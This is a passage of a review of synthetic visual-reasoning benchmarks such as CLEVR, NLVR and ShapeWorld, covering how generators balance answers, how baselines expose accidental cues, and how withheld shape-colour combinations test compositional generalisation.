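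A template can have up to 19 blanks, and most ways of filling them give a bad question. The generator therefore fills the blanks one at a time and abandons an attempt as soon as the scene rules it out. For example, if the scene has no sphere, the generator doesn't try any question about what is next to "the sphere".

The programs also show how much reasoning a question requires. Johnson and colleagues shortened each program to the fewest steps that still gave the right answer for its scene. Suppose a scene has two cubes, both brown, and only one is behind the cylinder. The question "What colour is the cube behind the cylinder?" isn't degenerate, because without the cylinder it would be unclear which cube is meant. Yet a model that ignores the cylinder will still answer "brown". On questions that ask for an attribute, the models' accuracy fell as the shortened programs got longer, but not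 as the full programs did. The number of steps in a question is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and a better estimate requires both the program and the scene.

Templates limit the language to what their writers thought of. To get more varied sentences, Suhr, Lewis and colleagues generated images by program and had people write the sentences for their dataset, NLVR (*A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, 2017). Each image has three boxes, each containing one to eight triangles, squares and circles. A worker saw four images and had to write one sentence that was true of the first two and false of the other two. The program had made two of the images by shuffling the objects in the other two between boxes. "There is a black circle" would usually fail, because the shuffled image contained a black circle too. Workers therefore had to describe how objects were grouped, as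 in "There is a box with 2 triangles of same color nearly touching each other."

These sentences much more often contain what a reasoning test needs than the questions people wrote about photographs for VQA. Suhr and colleagues found an exact number in 66% of a sample of their sentences, against about 12% of a sample of the VQA questions.

Nobody has written a rule for "nearly touching", so a program can't calculate whether a sentence containing it is true, and people have to judge. In a second round, workers labelled every pair of sentence and image again, and 8.2% of the labels differed from what the first round implied. Suhr and colleagues removed pairs that most judges found nonsensical and pairs without a clear majority, which is a human counterpart to ShapeWorld's third truth value. Human judgments reflect actual disagreement, but every new sentence costs money, and the dataset's 3,962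 different sentences cost $5,526 to collect and check. To get more items from them, Suhr and colleagues put the three boxes of each image into all six possible orders, which turned 15,374 pairs into 92,244.

Suhr and colleagues also gave some models the list of objects instead of the image. The best of these scored 67.7% on the public test set, compared with 66.1% for the best model that used images and 56.2% for always answering "true". Since perfect knowledge of the scene helped so little, the difficulty was probably in the sentences. The small number of training sentences may have contributed, since the model with the list scored 99.99% on the 3,163 it was trained on.

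Sentences people write about generated images still leave out what people say only about real things. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language* introduces a later dataset with photographs, on the grounds that NLVR and CLEVR "only partially reflect the challenges of language and vision."

### Scene first or statement first

All of these systems generate the scene first, and the sentence has to fit it. But random scenes rarely fit an interesting sentence. If all 56 pairings of shape and colour are equally likely, about one in 18,000 five-object scenes contains exactly three red squares. A program that generated descriptions from random scenes would produce "one red square" and "four shapes" far more often than "three red squares", and a model could learn that large numbers go with vague descriptions.

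Kuhnle limits this by having the program take only the shapes and colours from the scene. Before that, the program chooses the type of statement, the number or relation, whether the statement should be false and, if so, which part to change. For statements about numbers, the scenes are also less random, because each time the program picks a colour or shape, it becomes more likely to pick it again. Some statements still don't fit the scene, and the program then has to try another. Kuhnle and Copestake acknowledge that this makes it hard to produce every statement equally often.

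The alternative is to start from the statement and its answer and build a scene to match. *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* (Yang, Ganichev and colleagues, 2018) does this for COG, a generator of short image sequences with instructions that require a model to remember earlier images. Like CLEVR's questions, COG's instructions correspond to small programs, but the generator runs them backwards. Suppose the instruction is to say whether the circle and the square have the same colour. The generator first picks the answer, for instance "yes". It then picks one colour at random for both shapes, such as green, and places a green circle and a green square. Finally, it adds distractor objects and deletes any that would change the answer, such as a second circle in the same image.

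This gives the tester direct control over the answers, so "yes" and "no" can be equally common for every instruction, even if random scenes would rarely produce one of them. For CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues discarded surplus questions but could only make the spread of answers roughly even. Counting questions were hard to balance because few scenes contain nine or ten objects of the same description.

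A scene built to fit a sentence contains the objects the sentence needs, and their arrangement may give the answer away. Kuhnle chose to start with the scene partly for this reason. Generating a picture involves many more decisions than generating a short sentence about coloured shapes. A program that builds pictures to fit sentences can leave traces in any of those decisions, and these traces are harder to find than an uneven mix of words. Starting with the scene also matches formal semantics, in which a sentence is evaluated as true or false of a given world. Yang and colleagues' instructions, by contrast, can involve several objects in several images, so a program that generated random sequences until one fit would discard most of them.

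## Controlling the distribution, and the cues a generator lets in by accident

The configuration of a generator says which scenes and statements are possible. The tester also has to decide how often each kind should occur, because a model can exploit anything that occurs more often with one answer than with the other. There are three frequencies to control:

- how often each attribute value occurs (say, one object in seven is red);
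- how often each combination occurs (one object in 56 is a red square);
- how often each answer occurs, given the statement or given the image.

Ideally, a true/false test has P(true | statement) = 1/2 for every kind of statement and P(true | image) = 1/2 for every kind of image. A model that receives only one of the two inputs can then do no better than chance. Uniform distributions of attribute values and their combinations don't guarantee this, as a calculation below shows.

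Equal frequencies are unrealistic, since a few kinds of object and question dominate real life. Kuhnle notes that researchers generally prefer them for evaluation anyway, because a model then gains nothing by always giving the most common answer. Uncontrolled frequencies also distort average scores. On the VQA photographs, a 15% improvement on questions with "is" or "are" would raise the total by more than five points, while answering every "why" and "where" question perfectly would add only 4.1.

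### Even over what?

If ShapeWorld drew evenly from every possible selection of shapes and colours, most of its scenes would be crowded and practically none would have a single object. Of the 915 trillion possible selections, 79% have fifteen objects, and only 56 selections have one. ShapeWorld therefore draws the number of objects first and then fills the scene.

The problem is worse in other domains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated logic puzzles in simple English, with facts such as "Alice is happy", if-then rules, and a question about what follows. A puzzle could have 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. If every possible puzzle had been equally likely to be drawn, over 99.99% would have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They therefore also chose the numbers of adjectives and rules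 before generating each puzzle.

### Settling the answer before the scene

ShapeWorld takes only a statement's colours and shapes from the scene, and chooses everything else beforehand, including whether the statement will be true. Suppose the program instead wrote statements at random and checked them against random five-object scenes. "There is a red shape" would be true of 54% of the scenes and "There is a red square" of 9%. If the two forms were equally common, a model given no image could answer "true" to the first form and "false" to the second, and be right 73% of the time. Because ShapeWorld draws the truth value independently of the form, both forms should be true about half the time.

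The tester also chooses how the objects get their colours and shapes. In what Kuhnle calls the "random" mode, the program draws them independently for each object. The "reinforced" mode, described earlier with statements about numbers, makes repeats more likely. Suppose each of the seven colours starts with one ticket in a draw and gains another each time it is picked. The chance that all five objects in a scene have the same colour is then 1 in 66, compared with 1 in 2,401 for independent draws. Over many scenes, a seventh of the objects are red either way, but the reinforced draws concentrate them in fewer scenes.

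Kuhnle uses random attributes for statements about existence and relations, where it helps if a description fits only one object, and reinforced attributes for numbers and quantifiers, which need groups of similar objects. The mix also affects training, since some models learned unreliably when every scene had just one object.

### Even parts, uneven whole

The program can also work in the opposite order, starting with the statement. If the statement is "There is a red square", the program draws random scenes until it finds one that makes the statement true. Each scene it draws is equally likely to have any number of objects from one to ten, and each object is equally likely to be any of the 56 combinations of shape and colour.

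The chance that a given object is not a red square is 55/56. For a scene with n objects, the chance that at least one of them is a red square is

1 − (55/56)ⁿ,

which is 1.8% for one object and 16.5% for ten. The program therefore accepts ten-object scenes about nine times as often as one-object scenes. It hardly affects the false items, for which the program redraws until there is no red square, because most scenes of any size qualify.

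| Objects in the scene | Chance of containing a red square | Share of scenes for true items | Share of scenes for false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 14.4% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 9.2% |

Scenes for true items have 6.9 objects on average, and scenes for false items have 5.4. In a test with equally many true and false items, a model that answers "true" whenever a scene has six or more objects will be right 62% of the time, without recognizing red or squares. When a scene has only one object, "false" is right 85% of the time.

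The obvious fix is to choose the number of objects first and keep it fixed while redrawing the objects. This takes extra time because the program needs 56 attempts on average to find a suitable one-object scene, compared with six for a ten-object scene. But the number of objects then has the same distribution in true and false items.

A fainter cue remains after the repair if the statement can name any of the 56 pairings. A scene whose ten objects are all of different kinds makes ten of the 56 statements true. A scene with duplicates makes fewer true, so the program accepts it less often for a true item, and scenes for true items end up with slightly fewer duplicates than scenes for false ones. The difference is tiny, and a tester who checked only the number of objects would miss it. Kuhnle preferred to generate the scene first because of hidden cues like this.

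### Testing with half of the input

Testers can't list every such cue in advance, so they also train single-modality baselines, like the question-only model that exposed the regularities in the VQA data. If a baseline beats chance, its input contains a cue.

Kuhnle's image-only model stayed near 50% on most kinds of ShapeWorld statement. Its best result was 55%, on statements such as "The left square is red", which presuppose exactly two squares. It got 65% of the false items right but only 50% of the true ones, so Kuhnle suspects that certain arrangements of objects made a true statement less likely. The text-only model scored around 60% on most kinds of statement and never above 62%, except on pairs of claims joined by "and", "or" or "if", where it scored higher. Kuhnle traces most of this to colour-shape pairings that the program kept out of the training scenes but still used in some false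 statements.

How bad is 62%? If a cue gives away the answer to a fraction c of the items and the model guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

So a model would score 62% if it could answer 24% of the items from the cue and guessed on the rest, and 55% corresponds to 10%. Kuhnle concludes that the measures against bias largely worked. That seems fair for a score of 97%, which most models reached on simple existence statements, because the cue can't explain a score that high. The conclusion is less reassuring for lower scores. Kuhnle's simplest model with both inputs reached 72% on statements about numbers, which is 22 points above chance, but more than half of those points may be available from the text alone.

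### How CLEVR balances its answers

CLEVR has 28 possible answers overall, but a question about an object's colour has only eight and one about its size has two, so there is no single chance level for the whole dataset. In Kuhnle's experiments, the text-only model scored about 47% on CLEVR as a whole and the image-only model just over 20%. These scores are hard to interpret without a breakdown by question type.

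Johnson and colleagues balanced the answers within each question family, because a model could easily learn a skew among similarly worded questions. The generator discards some of the questions whose answers are already too common. This worked almost perfectly for questions about attributes. A text-only model scored close to what guessing gives, which is 50% on size, 12.5% on colour, 50% on material and 33.3% on shape.

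It worked less well for questions about existence, such as "Are there any red cubes?" Always giving the most common answer scored 50%, so "yes" and "no" were equally frequent. Yet the text-only model scored 60%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that questions with longer descriptions more often had the answer "no".

A rough calculation shows that this could produce a gap of that size. Suppose that all scenes have ten objects and that half of the questions ask about a "red cube" and half about a "large red cube". One kind of object in 24 is a red cube, so the chance that the scene contains one is 1 − (23/24)¹⁰, or 35%. For a large red cube, it is 1 − (47/48)¹⁰, or 19%. The generator now discards surplus "no" questions until both answers are equally common overall:

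| Description | "Yes" questions kept | "No" questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | 35 | 24 |
| large red cube | 19 | 30 |

The answers are balanced overall, with 54 "yes" and 54 "no". But a model that answers "yes" to the short description and "no" to the long one gets 60% right without an image. This is close to the observed score only by chance, because the real questions vary much more. Balancing the answers separately for each description length would remove this cue.

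Questions that compared two numbers had a similar weakness. One can guess without the image that a scene has more red things than large blue metal cubes, and the text-only model did better than always giving the most common answer. No model with the image beat the text-only model on questions that asked whether two numbers were equal.

Counting questions were the hardest to balance. Their answers run from zero to ten, so blind guessing would score 9% if they were evenly spread. Always giving the most common count scored 35%, and the text-only model scored 42%. The best model Johnson and colleagues tested reached 52%, so it gained only ten points from having the image. Without the baselines, its score could be mistaken for a crude ability to count.

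### Options that give the answer away

In multiple-choice tests, the list of options can also leak the answer. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) describes 6,000 generated puzzles of ten kinds. One kind follows Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from 1938. The model sees a three-by-three grid of tiles with the last one missing. The tiles change according to rules, such as taking a new colour in each column, and the model has to pick the missing tile from five options.

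The generator makes each of the four wrong options by changing exactly one attribute of the right one: its shape, colour, rotation or number of shapes. The purpose is to stop models from rejecting wrong options on superficial grounds. ShapeWorld changes a single detail of a true statement for much the same reason. With options, however, the method has a side effect. Suppose that the right tile shows two red triangles, unrotated:

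| Option | Shape | Colour | Rotation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | triangle | red | 0° | 3 |
| B | triangle | blue | 0° | 2 |
| C | triangle | red | 0° | 2 |
| D | square | red | 0° | 2 |
| E | triangle | red | 90° | 2 |

Four of the five options show triangles, four are red, four are unrotated and four have two shapes. Only C, the right answer, has the majority value for every attribute. A model could pick it without seeing the grid, and would score 100% where guessing gives 20%. Medeiros doesn't report scores for any model, so this failure is predicted from the design, not observed. A baseline that receives only the options would test the prediction.

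Two other kinds of puzzle in the set may have an even simpler flaw. One asks whether two graphs have the same structure, and the other asks whether a drawn knot can be untied into a plain loop. Both have only two possible answers, but the format calls for four wrong options, and the only type of wrong option Medeiros lists for them is the opposite answer. If all four wrong options show the opposite answer, a solver can find the right option by picking the one that differs.

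In ShapeWorld, changing a single detail does not create this problem, because the model judges one statement at a time and has no set of options to compare. For matrix puzzles, one fix is to take three attributes, choose the right value and one wrong value for each, and offer all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Each value then occurs in exactly four of the eight options, so a majority vote on any attribute is a tie. A model that sees only the options should score 12.5%, which is easy to check.

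Another fix is to remove the answer options. Medeiros also provides a version in which the model has to draw the missing tile, and a program compares the drawing with the correct one. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions is supposed to measure the gap between recognising a solution and constructing one. But if the model has learned to choose an answer by a vote among the options, part of that difference will come from the vote.

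### Text-only tests for pretrained models

Kuhnle trained the text-only baseline from scratch, so it could learn regularities in the statements. Testers of vision-language models often just withhold the image from a pretrained model. This shows what the model can already guess, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, but not what it could learn from the peculiarities of the test.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter check in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model on four of them, with the correct answers, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been used for scoring once. The model's gain over its score before training shows how much it can learn from the text of the test alone.

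The gain was largest on tests whose questions came from templates. Training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of real rooms, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. These gains came from simple patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench were "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42.

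By contrast, training the text-only model added nothing to its score on MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge whose questions don't follow templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably from general knowledge. The older kind of check, which involves no training, can also miss a large difference between tests. Before training, the text-only model scored about 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, which its makers had screened for questions answerable without the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

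The skew matters because developers often train on data from the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new VSI-Bench-style questions about different rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

They then removed 54% of the questions, targeting those whose answers could be guessed from answer statistics. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap between the two scores unchanged. The remaining test was smaller and lopsided, having lost 86% of its medium-difficulty questions about directions and only 2% of the easy ones. With filmed rooms, there is little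 to do except delete or rewrite questions, but a generator of artificial scenes can balance the answers instead, for example by making more scenes with five chairs.

### Cues that a baseline can't find

A low text-only score is weak evidence that a test is free of accidental cues. Brown and colleagues point out that a stronger model might find more cues, and that no text-only model can detect a cue that involves the image.

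One CLEVR question asks for the material of a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. If the front half of the image contains only one purple cube, a model can find it by looking there and ignoring the sphere. This shortcut uses both the question and the image, so neither a question-only nor an image-only baseline would reveal it. Johnson and colleagues found such questions by replacing "in front of the sphere" with "in the front half of the image" in the question programs and checking whether the answer stayed the same. On the questions where it changed, their best model did significantly worse at naming attributes. On questions about existence, no model beat always giving the most common answer. The scene lists made this check easy to run, but it only tests for a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

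Zhang and colleagues argue that some cues come from the task itself, so better sampling can't remove them all. In their logic puzzles, adding a rule can make more conclusions provable but never fewer. Puzzles with many rules therefore tend to have the answer "true" under almost any natural way of generating them, and in one of their datasets most puzzles with more than 40 rules did. They balanced the answers for puzzles with up to 80 rules, but many other statistics still correlated with the answer, and they consider it infeasible to remove all these correlations at once. Statements that a scene contains some object work the same way, because adding an object can make "There is a red square" true but never false.

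One experiment with logic puzzles suggests a way to check for cues without guessing what they are. The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. One method drew the facts and rules first and then worked out the answers, much as ShapeWorld and CLEVR do with scenes. The other drew the answers first and then chose facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce every possible puzzle. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on puzzles made by the first method and tested it on the hardest ones, which need six steps of reasoning. It scored 95.5% on new puzzles made by the first method and 57.3% on puzzles made by the second, though the rules of logic were the same in both.

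## Withholding combinations to test generalisation

BERT failed on puzzles that followed the same rules as its training puzzles when the researchers generated them differently. A tester can create such a difference deliberately by keeping chosen combinations out of the training data and using them only in the test. For example, the training data might contain red circles, red triangles, blue squares and green squares, with red squares appearing only in the test.

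A person who knows the words "red" and "square" can recognise a red square without ever having seen one. Researchers call this systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts correctly after learning each part in other combinations. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn discussed it in 1988 as systematicity. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of looking for a violin under a car, which few people have ever had to do but anybody could do as easily as looking for a cup on a table.

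A good score on ordinary test data doesn't show that a model can recognise new combinations of familiar shapes and colours, because it could get every test scene right by learning ShapeWorld's 56 pairings of shape and colour as unrelated kinds of object. If the training scenes had contained no red squares, such a model would have no basis for recognising one.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) formalises the requirement that no combination of the relevant attribute values may occur in both the training data and the test data. The rules that turn attributes into images and answers must also stay the same. Each value still has to occur somewhere in training, since a model can't learn to recognise hexagons without seeing any. In the paper's tests, every model failed on values that were absent from training.

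### Red squares in ShapeWorld

Kuhnle kept 13 of the 56 pairings out of the training scenes: red squares, green triangles, blue circles, yellow rectangles, magenta crosses, cyan ellipses, pentagons in red, green, blue or grey, and grey squares, triangles and circles. Most shapes and colours still appeared in nearly all their other pairings. Kuhnle limited pentagons to three colours and grey to four shapes to test how robust the generalisation was.

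The results date from 2019 and concern small models trained from scratch. One of them, FiLM, uses the sentence to compute a set of numbers by which it scales and shifts its representation of the image. Kuhnle trained it on simple existence statements, without overlapping objects, and varied the number of withheld pairings:

| Withheld pairings | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new scenes with familiar pairings | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
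| Accuracy on the test set, which includes withheld pairings | 85% | 84% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The test set also contains many statements about familiar pairings, so these averages overstate how well the models did on the new ones. On statements that named a withheld pairing, all the models that received both image and text scored between 28% and 30%.

Guessing about red squares would give the right answer about half the time, so a score of 30% means that the models tended to give the wrong one. Kuhnle takes this as a sign that they had overfitted the pairings they saw in training.

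### What the false statements taught

There is another possible explanation. ShapeWorld can make a true statement false by changing one detail, such as turning "There is a red circle" into "There is a red square". Kuhnle had banned red squares from the training scenes but not from the false statements, so every training statement that there was a red square was false.

In the main set of existence statements, 7.5% of the items with familiar scenes named a withheld pairing, and the text-only model got all of them right. If the training set had the same proportion, it contained about 37,500 such statements. A model that answered "false" to every statement naming a withheld pairing and "true" to everything else would score 57.5%, which is the 7.5% plus the half of the items that are true. That nearly explains the text-only model's usual score of around 60%.

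In the test, the same habit gives the wrong answer whenever there really is a red square. A model that always answers "false" when a statement names a withheld pairing will be right only when the statement is false, so it would score 30% if 70% of these statements were true. Kuhnle doesn't report what share of them were true. But the models did tend to answer "false" on the test set, where most of them gave that answer to 67% or 68% of the items, and they had no such tendency on familiar pairings.

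I infer from these figures that the leak caused much of the below-chance score. Confirming this would require training a model without the leaked statements.

Until someone does that, the 28 to 30% is weak evidence that the models couldn't combine "red" with "square", because their training had also taught them to reject the phrase.

Other results in the thesis don't depend on the phrase. "There is a square" doesn't mention a withheld pairing, and it was often true in training. Yet FiLM's accuracy on statements that mentioned only a shape fell from 100% to 86% in scenes with one object, and from 95% to 68% in scenes with more. Statements that mentioned only a colour remained easy. Most likely, FiLM often failed to recognise red squares as squares, which the leak can't explain. The test scenes also contain numbers of objects that never occurred in training, but that can't explain the drop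 in scenes with one object.

"There is a red square" is false of every scene in the training set, so balancing the answers wouldn't have prevented the leak. The tester needs another rejection rule to keep the phrase out of the false statements as well.

### Cubes and cylinders that swap colours

CLEVR's version of the test is the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT). In Condition A, cubes are only blue, brown, grey or yellow, and cylinders are only the other four of CLEVR's eight colours. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can be any colour in both conditions. Condition A therefore leaves out 32 of CLEVR's 96 kinds of object.

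Johnson and colleagues trained models on Condition A and tested them on both conditions. The spheres served as a control, and the models named their colours about equally well in each condition. The best model's accuracy on the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on their materials fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy on materials didn't fall. Johnson and colleagues explain that the models had seen metal cubes and red metal objects in training, which was enough for them to recognise that a red metal cube is metal.

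The wording of the questions also provides a cue. In Condition A, the answer to "What colour is the cube?" is never "red", so a model can use the word "cube" to rule out half of the colours. In Condition B, doing this rules out every correct answer. A model that always did so would score 0% on such questions, so the best model must have relied on the image instead about half the time.

Later models do better but still lose a lot. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) compares ten of them, including its own model, DEAL, which practises on recombined parts of its internal representations. Some of the results are:

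| Model | Extra help | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | none | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| NS-VQA | question programs | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| MDETR | pretraining on 1.3 million image-text pairs | 99.8% | 76.7% |
| LXMERT | pretraining on several datasets | 99.1% | 86.7% |
| DEAL | none | 99.2% | 88.2% |

These scores cover all questions, including those about spheres, so the losses on the affected questions are probably larger. The scores on Condition A also don't predict the ranking on Condition B. NS-VQA had one of the two best scores on familiar combinations and the worst on new ones. It translates the image into a list of objects and the question into a program, then runs the program on the list. The program runs equally well for any colour, so the errors most likely arose when NS-VQA made the list.

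### New combinations of words

A tester can also leave the images alone and recombine the questions. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019), in *CLOSURE*, noticed that CLEVR uses phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" only in certain kinds of question. For instance, its questions that compare two objects always pick out the objects by description or position, never by a match with a third object. The researchers wrote templates that put the matching phrases into seven kinds of question where CLEVR never has them. One kind asks how many things are either cubes or cylinders of the same size as the red object. Anyone who can answer CLEVR's questions can answer this one too.

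For each of the seven tests, the models were also scored on the most similar questions in CLEVR, to check that low scores didn't simply mean the questions were hard. FiLM scored 93% on one test, 62% to 66% on three, and 34% to 41% on the three with "and" or "or". NS-VQA scored over 95% on the four tests without those words, but 33%, 50% and 70% on the other three. The images were of a familiar kind, and NS-VQA's failures came from translating the questions into programs.

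Module networks assemble a network to fit each question, and researchers designed them so that their parts could be recombined. But when Bahdanau and colleagues gave an existing module network the correct program for each question, it still did worse on six of the seven tests than on familiar questions. During training, the modules had apparently adapted to the ones they usually worked with. A new version, whose modules passed each other a single short list of numbers instead of a full map of the image, matched its accuracy on familiar questions in nearly all the tests.

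Bahdanau and colleagues reduced these failures by adding 36 examples of each new kind of question to the training data, 252 in all, and repeating them 300 times. Given the correct programs for these examples, NS-VQA reached 100% accuracy on every test. MAC, a model that answers in several steps and keeps a memory between them, rose from 64% to 93% on the "and" questions but remained 5 to 20 points below its usual accuracy on most tests. After this training the combinations are no longer new, so the tests measure how quickly a model learns them.

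### How many combinations a model needs to see

The earlier study with the violin example varied the number of combinations directly. Its test, SQOOP, shows five letters or digits scattered over an image and asks, for example, whether there is an A to the left of a B. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, each character on the left side of a question has only one partner on the right side in training. Models therefore train on 144 questions, under 3% of the total, and are tested on the rest.

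Every version has a million training examples, so the hardest version has about 7,000 images for each question. Even so, FiLM was wrong on 35% of the new questions and MAC on 14%, whereas both were wrong on less than 1% when all the questions had occurred in training. When each character has only one partner, the first character in a question determines the second, so a model can learn the pair as a unit. A module network with a tree-shaped layout, which looked for each character separately and then compared their positions, solved every version.

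MAC's results varied widely around their average. In three of fifteen training runs with the same model and settings, it generalised almost perfectly, with an error rate of about 0.5%. Training a model only once may therefore give a misleading result in either direction.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, also find that the variety of combinations matters more than the amount of data. They trace success to a particular structure, in which a model represents a combination as the sum of its parts. If v(red square) = v(red) + v(square), and likewise for other pairings, then

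v(red square) = v(red circle) + v(blue square) − v(blue circle),

so three familiar pairings determine the new one. A model with this structure could work out all of ShapeWorld's 56 pairings from 14, for instance from circles in all seven colours and the other seven shapes in blue. Kuhnle's training scenes contained 43. They were enough in principle, but the models hadn't learned a structure that made use of them.

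The more attributes an object has, the more ways there are to withhold a combination. Camposampiero and colleagues describe the difficulty with an index c, the number of attribute values that a test object is guaranteed to share with some training object. Suppose size, shape and colour matter and small blue cubes are withheld. With c = 2, the training data still contain small blue spheres, small red cubes and large blue cubes, so each pair of the withheld object's values still appears. With c = 1, some pairs are missing too. For example, there may be no small cubes of any colour.

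They trained over 5,000 image models to name the attributes of objects in six datasets. Nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations. On two of the datasets, most models were also close to 100% accurate on new combinations if every pair of values was familiar, but struggled at c = 1. A model that had learned "small cube" as a unit could pass the test with familiar pairs but would fail at c = 1, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing c.

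Under their scoring, an answer counts only if every attribute is right, so a model that named each of four attributes correctly 70% of the time, independently, would score only 24%. On CLEVR scenes, a standard network scored 25% on withheld combinations. Giving each attribute its own first layer raised this to 54%. Giving each attribute a separate network also raised it to 54%, but made the model several times larger.

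Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, repeated the experiment with questions about richly textured scenes. They reserved 20% of the possible objects for the test and trained on ever smaller shares of the rest, always with 40,000 images. They compared two ways of representing an image. DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, describes it as a grid of 256 patches. The object-centric version condenses this into seven vectors, roughly one for each object. The table gives the accuracy of their larger question-answering network on the reserved objects:

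| Scenes | Share of possible objects in training | DINOv2 patches | Object-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 80% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| CLEVRTex | 40% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| CLEVRTex | 20% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Super-CLEVR | 10% | 68.1% | 64.6% |
| Super-CLEVR | 5% | 63.0% | 60.8% |
| Super-CLEVR | 1% | 51.7% | 52.1% |

The object-centric version had a clear advantage only with a smaller question-answering network, where it led by 6 to 12 points on CLEVRTex. Variety in the training data mattered far more. On familiar objects, accuracy rose as variety fell, because there was less to learn, so the models that generalised worst would have scored highest on an ordinary test.

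Kapl and colleagues also trained a network that received the true list of objects instead of the image. It scored almost 100% on the reserved CLEVRTex objects after training on 80% of the possible objects, but struggled to reach 80% after training on 20%. The network had correct information about the objects in both cases, so part of the failure at 20% came from how it had learned to use the attributes.

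The shares in the table aren't comparable across kinds of scene. Super-CLEVR's objects have many attributes, not all of which matter for the questions. With 20% of its objects in training, the models did as well on the reserved objects as on those they were trained on, so Kapl and colleagues reduced the share to 1%.

### Models that may have seen the combination before

All these designs depend on knowing what was in a model's training data. Kuhnle could be sure that red squares were new to the models because they had been trained only on ShapeWorld. A vision-language model has already been trained on a huge collection of pictures and captions, which almost certainly includes red squares. Its developers may not let outsiders search that collection, so a tester who withholds a pairing from the generator may still not know whether it is new to the model.

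In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) rendered CLEVR-style scenes with four shapes in eight colours. They withheld some of the 32 pairings while fine-tuning three pretrained models (training them further on a small amount of new data). CLIP matches images with captions, ViLT processes image and text together, and the third model turns the image generator Stable Diffusion into a classifier. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP identified 87% of single objects from the withheld pairings, compared with 81% from the pairings meant for training, so the withheld pairings were no less familiar to CLIP than the others.

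After fine-tuning, the models chose among all 32 pairings in the one-object test and among five captions in the two-object test, where guessing would give 20%.

| Task | Model | Familiar pairings | Withheld pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | CLIP | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| One object | ViLT | 94.7% | 77.2% |
| One object | Stable Diffusion | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Two objects | CLIP | 75.4% | 23.4% |
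| Two objects | ViLT | 99.9% | 83.5% |
| Two objects | Stable Diffusion | 51.9% | 73.0% |

Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 34.3% on withheld pairings in two-object scenes, so fine-tuning on the familiar pairings made it worse at the new ones. When every caption named a withheld pairing, it scored 80%, but that version was also easier because it had three captions instead of five and none swapped the two objects' colours. Results for captions about left and right differed in the same way. When every caption named a withheld combination, CLIP scored 94% and the Stable Diffusion classifier 87%. When the models chose among five captions, including one with the wrong direction and one with the shapes in the wrong order, CLIP scored 35%, Stable Diffusion 38% and ViLT 26%.

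Pearson and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP only on correct captions. An earlier study also used incorrect captions, and its CLIP model did worse on withheld pairings. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the incorrect captions included the withheld pairings, which taught the model to avoid them. If so, the leak in ShapeWorld's false statements also occurred with a pretrained model.

Experimenters can regain control over what a model has seen by training it from scratch. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) does this for CLIP, using training sets in which the experimenters chose which kinds of object appear in which styles of picture. It finds that generalisation requires variety in the styles, and that a model can fail to generalise even when it has seen the object and the style separately. The drawback is that these models have seen much less than the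 ones people use. However, Camposampiero and colleagues found that networks pretrained on photographs generally did worse on withheld combinations than networks trained from scratch.

If the pretraining data are available, a tester can instead look up which combinations they contain. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) builds a separate test set for each CLIP model, containing only combinations missing from that model's training data. The tester can't choose which combinations to withhold, as they could with a generator, but the combinations are still guaranteed to be new to the model.

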